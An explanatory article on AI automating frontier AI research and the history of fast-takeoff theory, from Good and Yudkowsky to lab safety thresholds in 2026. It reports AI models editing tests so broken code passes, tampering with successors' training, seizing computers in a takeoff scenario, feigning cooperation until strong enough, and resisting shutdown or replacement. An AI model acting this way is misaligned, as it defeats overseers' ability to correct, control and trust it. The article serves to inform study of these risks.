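# Why AI researchers warn about AI-assisted development of frontier models, and how this differs from the fear of fast takeoff

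## How frontier models are built, and which parts AI now does

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. A few companies, called frontier labs, train these models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People often confuse two worries about where this work leads. The older one, which dates to the 1950s, is that AI could become vastly more capable very quickly from any cause, such as a new insight, a surplus of computing hardware, or a machine that improves its own design. The newer one is about the labs handing the work of building frontier models to AI systems, which they are already doing. Many researchers fear that this will push progress beyond anyone's control, or take people out of the work that keeps AI systems safe.

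The two worries overlap because AI that builds better AI is one route to very fast progress, but a person can hold one without the other. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that handing AI development over to AI is dangerous even if progress continues at today's pace, since a system with bad aims could tamper with the training and testing of its successors. Someone else might expect a sudden leap from better hardware and care little about whether people or AI write the code.

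### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge quantity of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. Developers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the network repeatedly predict the next small piece of a sequence, using an enormous body of text, code and other data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would have reduced the error and adjusts the weights accordingly. The network picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning because they all help with prediction. The resulting model is good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions. A training run can take three months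 or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

Post-training covers everything the developer does to the weights after pre-training. It often begins with examples of good answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempts, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training.

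Much of the work on alignment also happens here. Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals and values its developers intend. RL makes this hard because it strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. For example, a model that edits the tests so that a broken program passes may score as well as one that fixes the program.

Developers evaluate a model both during and after training. They measure what it can do, whether it could help with something dangerous such as a cyberattack, and whether it behaves as intended when cheating would help it complete a task. The first users are often inside the company that built the model, a practice known as internal deployment. Many of them now use the model as an agent, which means that software connects it to tools so it can run programs, read the results and continue through many steps. An agent inside a lab can work on the next model.

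Building a frontier model takes compute, data and algorithms. Compute means the computing hardware and the time on it. It limits the size of the network a lab can train, the amount of data it can train on, and the number of experiments its staff can run on the side. In an interview quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the AI researcher Noam Brown guessed that a lab with the most brilliant people in the world and a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than labs make now. Data supplies the examples the model learns from. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the stock of internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and labs have come to rely more on synthetic data and on the model's own scored attempts. Algorithms are the methods, from the layout of the network to the rule that updates the weights. A better algorithm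 lets a lab reach the same ability with less compute.

New chips and data centres take years to manufacture and build, whereas a lab can use better software (algorithms, data and code) almost at once. For example, it can give a better model to the people and agents who are building the next one.

### Six phases of the work

The stages of training are a poor guide to what staff do all day, since tasks such as writing code for an experiment occur in every stage. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks that staff do, sorted into six phases. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 jobs in the US economy into tasks, and economists use it to track automation. Its entry for computer research scientists is too broad to help here. The first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware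 and software". Three Epoch AI researchers drew up their narrower list from existing literature and brainstorming, and they call it a first attempt.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applied the same six phases to the work the company's researchers hand to coding agents. The table gives the scope of each phase and one example task.

| Phase | Scope | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choose whether to commit a large amount of compute to scaling up a project |
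| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Specify an experiment that would show whether a new training method works |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write and debug the code for that experiment |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watch a training run, catch a fault and restore the run to health |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Find out why a model scored poorly on a standard test |
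| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write a memo with the main results |

By August 2026 OpenAI's researchers were using agents in all six phases, though very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work more coarsely into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). In both, the company found that its model, Claude, was weak at judging which goals to pursue.

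Any such list is limited because it describes how people organise the work. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might make progress in very different ways, and may not need steps such as writing memos.

### One improvement, from idea to training run

Most of the work consists of small improvements like the following invented example. In one common form of RL, the model tries each practice problem several times, say sixteen. The algorithm then strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average and weakens those that scored below it. If all sixteen attempts succeed or all sixteen fail, every attempt scores exactly the average, so the weights barely move and the compute is mostly wasted. A researcher suggests recording how often the model solves each problem, skipping the ones it always or never solves, and using the compute on the rest.

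Someone has to **decide** which ideas most deserve staff time and computing power. An AI agent can suggest more ideas and help rank them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

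**Design.** A fair test of the idea compares two runs of a small model, one with the change and one without, using equal compute and a set of fresh problems for the final score. An agent can draft this design from a short description, and agents can sometimes do much more. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents received an open problem in AI safety, proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

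**Build.** The agent rewrites the part of the training code that selects problems, adds tests and prepares the practice set. AI has taken over more of the visible labour in this phase than in any of the other five; Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026. An automated reviewer at Anthropic also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it enters the shared codebase. People still review code, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

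**Run.** The two small runs start on the cluster, and an agent monitors them. If one crashes, the agent can often find out why. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer pointed Claude at the problem with little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. This work would normally take two to three days. Agents are much less dependable elsewhere in the pipeline. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

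**Analyze.** Suppose the run with the change reaches the same score on 20% less compute. An agent can draw the graphs, repeat the comparison with other random starting points and suggest explanations. But a short experiment could overstate the saving, because a problem that the model never solves in the first week might have become solvable, and useful, in the third. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the size of a frontier model, although they can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. Deciding which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach, is part of what researchers call research taste, which Anthropic counts among the things that people still do better than AI.

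**Communicate.** The agent writes a memo on the result, with graphs and any remaining uncertainties, for whoever is responsible for the next large training run. The work then returns to the first phase with far more at stake, because a fault that wasted a few hours on a small model could spoil months of training on a large one. Pistillo and colleagues found that senior people at the labs, such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees, still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

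An improvement gets into a frontier model only if every phase goes well. Even an excellent experiment is no use if its code has a bug or nobody reads the memo. OpenAI likewise says of its own research that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. Faster coding alone therefore may not speed up progress by the same amount.

### From assistance to recursive self-improvement

Epoch AI rates each of its tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is useful for looking things up, and at 2, it speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly leads. At 3, the AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

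AI-assisted development is the use of AI for part of this work while people direct it. Research automation is the replacement of human labour by AI in the research and engineering that improve AI, and it ranges from partial to full. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026 and no measured part at level 5, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that such totals could hide a particular line of research in which AI already leads every task. They also distinguish between handing over the work itself, the review of that work, and the decisions. A lab might automate nearly all of the work while people still make the decisions.

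In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. People use the term differently, which causes some confusion. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, while OpenAI has also applied it to cases in which people remain involved. "Full" RSI unambiguously means RSI that needs no human contribution.

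None of these terms implies a particular speed, but "intelligence explosion" does. Chan, Winter and colleagues define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. A software-driven intelligence explosion is one that comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, on roughly fixed hardware. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. RSI could produce a fast takeoff, but it could also run for years without one if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

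No lab has reached full RSI. Anthropic wrote in June 2026, "We are not there yet." In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

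## 1951 to 2023: the theory of fast takeoff

Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the idea of a fast takeoff in a 1951 lecture on machines that learn from experience, long before any program could write another program. He concluded, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He thought the machines would improve by learning and by talking to each other, but did not argue that they would design their successors.

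That argument came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing. Good sketched it in a 1959 lecture at IBM and published the best-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

### Good's argument, step by step

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
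3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three steps are hard to dispute if someone has built such a machine. The fourth follows only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly, a premise Good did not state. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but the total gain stays below 20 points. Most of the later dispute is about this premise.

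Good spent more effort on whether anyone would build the machine. The British computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of average human intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. He also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

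In Good's account, people build the first ultraintelligent machine and machines make the improvements after that. He didn't say how long the intelligence explosion would take, but he expected plenty of notice before it. He thought the best intellectual work would first come from people and computers in very close partnership, and that by about 1980 their successes would attract large grants. Good favored building the machine, and his paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one soon, although he conceded that its value to humanity could be negative.

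Good had almost no evidence to go on in 1965, and he speculated openly. Some of his guesses now look accurate. He expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly through reinforcement, and to be fluent in ordinary language. But he also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before 2000.

The journalist Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

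### One machine or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a debate held on a blog in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had spent years working on how to make a self-improving machine safe. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. They disagreed about how fast this could happen and whether it would happen inside a single system or across an economy full of AI systems and people.

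Yudkowsky's case depends on a distinction between the process that makes improvements and the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not improve natural selection. People invented writing, science and computers with brains that have the same basic parts as those of the first farmers. In both cases the products improved while the process behind them stayed nearly constant. Yudkowsky thought the rare exceptions, such as the evolution of sexual reproduction, marked the great turning points in the history of life. An AI that could rewrite its own code would end this separation, because each improvement to the code would also improve the system making the improvements.

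He compared this with compound interest. Someone who spends the interest on a bond earns the same amount every year, but someone who reinvests it earns an amount proportional to what is already saved, so the savings grow exponentially. At 10% a year, $100 earns $500 over fifty years if the owner spends the interest, and grows to nearly $12,000 if the owner reinvests it. Human knowledge already seemed to grow exponentially while brains stayed the same, so Yudkowsky expected much steeper growth once brains improved too. If the early improvements were too small to lead to more, he expected progress to stop. He thought a steady, manageable pace between these two outcomes was unlikely.

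A takeoff might also start with a sudden supply of hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already identified. In his scenario, it then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, which gives it ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times faster at improving itself, fifty years of work would take five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system. People might get very little warning, because the AI would have looked stuck until then.

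Hanson had opened the debate with a story about UberTool, a company whose tools help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had foreseen the future of computing earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these insights usually come from a large community of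 builders and users.

He did expect AI to change the world enormously. Based on how farming and then industry had sped up growth, he estimated that the world economy could come to double in between a month and a year. But he expected the gains to be spread over many competing systems and firms, because information leaks and competitors copy what works. People would see the change coming in prices, products and growth figures.

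Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had been too weak, since a mouse does little to improve the mind of the person who designs the next mouse. Hanson objected that this argument relied on a new and untested theory of what drives progress, whereas economists had studied innovation for decades. In a later round, *Foom Debate, Again*, Yudkowsky complained that people can choose from unlimited analogies and that everyone chooses a different one.

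Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had any data on AI systems doing AI research, because no such systems existed. Progress since then has looked more like Hanson's picture in one respect, since frontier models have come from large staffs, a great deal of hardware and a long series of small improvements. But this is weak evidence about what would happen if AI systems replaced the staff, which was the case Yudkowsky cared about.

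### How much does one improvement buy?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the premise missing from Good's fourth step as a question about returns on investment. If an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, how much intelligence does it gain?

He illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction's growth depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its radiation doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission fragments. Without those late neutrons, the same *k* would have doubled the radiation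 every tenth of a second.

So the speed of the reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it returns. Yudkowsky applied this to AI by comparing an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% in an hour. If the owner can keep reinvesting, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in the same year. He therefore expected a self-improving AI to work on its own code, which it could change quickly, long before it built chip factories.

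He then described three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each further gain costs many times more than the last. Chess gave some support to this, since a fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each equal step up in its rating.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI systems join the world economy, do a growing share of its thinking, and raise its growth rate gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
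- **Explosion (*k* far above 1, with short rounds).** One AI improves itself until it is far beyond people, and then uses its abilities to build new physical technology.

Yudkowsky favoured the third, mainly because of human evolution. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve, each successive step should have taken evolution far longer. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was a great oversimplification. The fossil record is also a poor guide to engineering, because evolution could not use engineers' methods and different things may have been difficult for it.

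Yudkowsky argued that Good had assumed far more than he needed to by requiring an AI that beat every human at everything. An AI could start an explosion if it were good enough at computer science, even if it were bad at, say, charming people. His upper limit on the ability needed was an AI equivalent to the mathematician John von Neumann, running quickly and in many copies, because if even that could not build a better AI, neither could people. He guessed that the real threshold was well below it. This brought the theory much closer to research automation, because it made skill at AI research the ability to watch.

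Yudkowsky still expected one project to do most of the improving alone, though he was less sure of this than in 2008, because chess programs had improved faster after their developers began to share code. He argued that in a fast enough takeoff, a lead of seven days could become an unbridgeable gap. He gave no firm answer on how much notice people would get. He thought the stage between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence could last years or seconds, and he was very unsure what signs of competence the AI would show during it.

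Yudkowsky treated predicting protein shapes as a milestone that an AI might reach late in its self-improvement, just before it built molecular machines. But in 2020 DeepMind largely solved that problem with AlphaFold, a specialised system that could not improve itself.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reduced the question of speed to one equation:

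**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether it comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, or roughly how much effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. Progress speeds up if optimization power rises faster than recalcitrance.

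An invented example shows why both matter. A system starts with 10 points of ability. Its developers put in 10 units of work a year, and each extra point takes 5 units, so the system gains 2 points a year. If the system then begins to work on itself and contributes as many units a year as it has points, the total is 20 units at first, and the gain doubles to 4 points a year. How fast the system improves after that depends on recalcitrance.

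| Who does the work | What happens to recalcitrance | Ability after four years |
|---|---|---|
| People only | Stays at 5 | 18 |
| People and the system | Rises in proportion to total work | 26 |
| People and the system | Stays at 5 | About 35 |
| People and the system | Halves whenever total work doubles | 90 |

In the second row, the extra work only keeps pace with the extra difficulty, and ability rises in a straight line. In the third, ability grows exponentially. In the last, the equation gives an infinite result at the end of the fifth year, so the assumption about recalcitrance has to fail before then. The example begins at what Bostrom called the crossover, after which the system's own efforts contribute more to its improvement than everyone else's do.

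Bostrom gave several reasons to think recalcitrance could be low near human level. A system might lack only one key idea, so that its ability jumps when somebody finds it. There might be a "hardware overhang", meaning that enough computers already exist to run many copies of the new software or to run it very fast. The system could also read much of what people have written. Optimization power would probably rise at the same time, because a promising system attracts money and staff even before it can help design itself.

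Bostrom divided takeoffs into fast ones, which last minutes, hours or days, moderate ones, which last months or years, and slow ones, which last decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely. In a fast one, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late to respond. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, describes a slow takeoff in which fifty years pass between AI of average human intelligence and AI that outdoes everyone. People could spend those years testing AI systems and building institutions. Bostrom also warned that an AI's good behaviour might not show that it was safe, since an AI with bad aims would have a reason to cooperate until it was strong enough to stop cooperating.

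The formula organises the argument, but it fits any takeoff speed with the right assumptions, because intelligence has no agreed unit and nobody in 2014 could measure how recalcitrance changes as systems improve. Economists later framed the question in terms of something measurable, the returns to research effort (*r*). Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI.

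The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction, partly because the AI systems of the day could barely guide a robot to open a door. That was a fair description of the technology, but it had little bearing on Bostrom's argument, which was about what would happen after AI reached human level and did not depend on that being close.

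### Chollet: intelligence does not work alone

François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created a widely used software library for neural networks, disputed the theory's basic assumption in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), that intelligence is a quantity inside a brain or a program which its owner can increase. He argued that intelligence is always the ability to deal with particular problems in a particular setting, with a particular body. For example, a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not cope for long.

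He also argued that most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, books, tools and other people. No single human brain has designed anything more intelligent than itself. Civilization as a whole might do so over many generations, and one clever machine would be a small addition to it.

Chollet's main evidence was the history of science, which already improves itself because better science leads to better instruments and computers, which lead to better science. The number of researchers and their resources had grown exponentially, but he judged that progress was about linear. The easy discoveries are made first, researchers have to spend more time keeping up with each other, and when one part of the work speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck. He expected AI to continue this pattern, with civilization making the improvements where everyone could see them.

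Yudkowsky had already answered part of this in the 2008 debate. He pointed out that nobody gets far by telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment. Civilization's methods help only a brain that can use them, so the brain must matter a great deal. The claim about linear progress is also hard to check, because it depends on how one measures a discovery. Chollet's point about civilization is stronger against a lone program in a basement than against a company that runs thousands of AI researchers and gives them the same papers, tools and computers as its human staff.

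His point about bottlenecks has lasted better, and every serious model of takeoff since then has had to account for it. Researchers remain divided. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier labs.

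### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, accepted that AI would transform the world and eventually do so quickly. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he disputed how much would happen beforehand and proposed a test that both sides could use. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

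At 3% annual growth, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Suppose output is 100 in 2040. If it reaches 200 in 2044 and 400 in 2045, the takeoff is slow. If it reaches only 113 in 2044 and then 226 in 2045, the takeoff is fast. In the second case, output also doubles over the four years from 2041 to 2045, but the word "complete" excludes that period because the doubling depends on the jump in the final year.

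Even a "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest economic growth in history. Christiano pointed out that it also means AI has larger effects sooner, because weaker but already extremely valuable AI systems would exist in the years before superintelligence. In a fast takeoff, the world would look fairly normal until shortly before superintelligence arrives.

He argued for the slow version on the grounds that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. Many people will be trying, and a slightly worse system would still be worth a fortune. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it, and it will already have sped up progress by the time the better one appears. In this picture, a great many people and AI systems do the improving together, which is close to what Hanson had described.

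Christiano also answered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which supporters of fast takeoff often cite as evidence that a small change in a brain can produce a huge jump in ability. He argued that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science, so the capacity for technology could stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly once it became useful. AI developers aim directly at useful abilities, so they would make the intermediate gains along the way.

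The weakness in Christiano's argument is its assumption that a slightly less powerful version of a powerful AI would already be useful. Some technologies do nothing until the last part is in place, and he acknowledged that AI could be one of them. His test also measures takeoff by world output, and a lab could automate its own research and keep the resulting model for internal use well before world output changed much. The economic effects of a takeoff that is slow by his test could therefore give plenty of warning or come too late, depending on how quickly AI spreads outside the labs.

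### Davidson puts AI research into a growth model

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, turned much of this dispute into a simulation with *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He defined takeoff as the period from when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could perform all of them.

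The model measures progress in "effective compute", which multiplies the amount of computing in a training run by the efficiency of the algorithms. A lab that uses 100 times as much computing, with algorithms that are 100 times as efficient, has 10,000 times the effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that AI that could do 100% of tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that could do 20%.

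The simulation then runs in a loop:

1. The effective compute of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can perform.
2. AI takes over those tasks in the wider economy and in the research that improves chips and algorithms.
3. The added labour speeds up that research, though each further advance takes more effort than the last.
4. Better chips and algorithms, together with rising investment, increase the effective compute of the next training run.

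The tasks that AI can't yet do slow down research as a whole, because research depends on them and people still have to do them. This is Chollet's bottleneck expressed mathematically. As AI takes over the remaining tasks, human work limits progress less, and the feedback between better AI and faster AI research grows stronger.

The median result was a takeoff of about three years. Effective compute would have to double about every twelve weeks on average to cover a 10,000-fold gap in that time. Davidson thought the step from full automation of cognitive work to superintelligence would probably take less than another year.

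A three-year takeoff falls between the positions of 2008. The improvement comes from an entire industry of people, AI systems and chip makers, as Hanson expected, but it's fast enough to leave governments very little time to respond. AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive work would be a visible warning, because it would be worth trillions of dollars a year. Its value would also attract the investment that drives the rest of the takeoff, which would help to shorten the time available.

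Davidson had much better evidence than any earlier writer. He could draw on decades of data on how research effort translates into better chips, and on newer estimates of how fast algorithms were improving and how much labs were spending on training. But nobody had directly measured how much AI sped up AI research, and the three-year result depends heavily on the gap of 10,000 times, which was a judgement. With a smaller gap, the same model produces a takeoff of well under a year.

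## 2023 to 2025: automated research becomes a company goal and a named danger

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human level and have it do much of the alignment work. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. OpenAI intended the automated researcher to help make AI safe, but a system that can do alignment research can probably do most other AI research too.

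### Forecasts, a first case and two dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on that team, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year. In four years this growth had helped turn GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, into GPT-4, which he compared to a bright high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by 2027 and thought it could plausibly produce models able to do an AI researcher's job. A lab could then run millions of copies, which might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At the existing rate, a decade of progress meant roughly a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency.

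One objection is that a million automated researchers would still have to share one company's computers. Aschenbrenner accepted that this would slow them down, but expected them to make up for it by choosing better experiments and making fewer mistakes. He had no measurements to support that expectation, and research taste is still a weak point of AI systems.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI agents speed up its algorithmic progress by 50%. By March 2027 it has an AI that codes better than any person, but progress is only about four times as fast as it would be without AI, because research involves more than coding. Later that year the AI systems take over the research itself, and the human staff struggle to follow it.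 The company's best model secretly tries to make its successor loyal to it rather than to the company. For much of the story, the public has no access to OpenBrain's strongest models. Several of the authors thought real events would probably take longer.

Both forecasts were mostly extrapolation, but a small real case appeared within weeks of *AI 2027*. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves computer programs. The company's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That would be about a day on a three-month run. The calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up the code for attention,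 another operation inside these models, by up to 32.5%, and found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

Gemini had therefore helped speed up the training of Gemini, which is a very weak version of the loop Yudkowsky described. The method works only where a program can score the results, and people still chose the problems and wrote the tests.

Field and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already named automating scientific discovery as a main priority. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an automated research intern, running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, by September 2026. He also set a goal of having a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Altman said OpenAI might fail completely,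 but that the public ought to know about the goals because the effects could be so large. OpenAI announced the intern in September 2026, as planned.

### The thresholds in the labs' safety rules

The same companies were also writing rules for what to do if they succeeded. These rules, called safety frameworks, list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the lab will take when a model has them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. OpenAI initially included self-improvement in a broad category called "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. In April 2025 it made self-improvement a separate category because, according to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and could have severe consequences that are hard to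 predict.

In 2025 the three best-known labs each had two thresholds for AI research.

| Company | One threshold | The other threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can fully automate entry-level AI research | The model can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute |
| OpenAI | "High": the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": the model can fully automate AI research and development |
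| Google DeepMind | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

OpenAI gave two signs that a model had reached Critical. The early sign is an agent that does a research scientist's work better than any person. The late sign is developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that it originally took about twenty.

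The early sign would give more warning, but there is no agreed test for it. The late sign is easier to measure but would appear only after months of acceleration. Several of the other thresholds have one of these weaknesses.

The companies also described the danger differently. In a passage quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind worried that someone could misuse a model that speeds up AI progress to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. OpenAI worried that new abilities could appear faster than its staff could find and deal with the risks, including the risk of losing control of the system.

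OpenAI's rules require stronger security controls at High and a halt to further development at Critical until the company has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. None of its models had reached High by July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In September the company tested GPT-6 Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78%, below the level the company treats as an indication of High. Astra also did well at speeding up the training of a very small language model, but OpenAI noted that this did not show it could design and run training at frontier scale. Its successor reached High in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside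 it, did not reach High.

OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed these lines. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* pointed out that outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. It also objected that OpenAI had never defined the safeguards that would allow development to resume after a halt. That is a serious gap, because a company under commercial pressure would have to choose those safeguards when it had the most to lose by stopping.

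Anthropic has changed its rules more. Its policy had required that, once a model could automate entry-level AI research, the company write an argument identifying the main risks from a model with bad aims and explaining how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that it was becoming hard to be sure and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

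Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy. The new measure was whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling the rate of improvement is probably much harder, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

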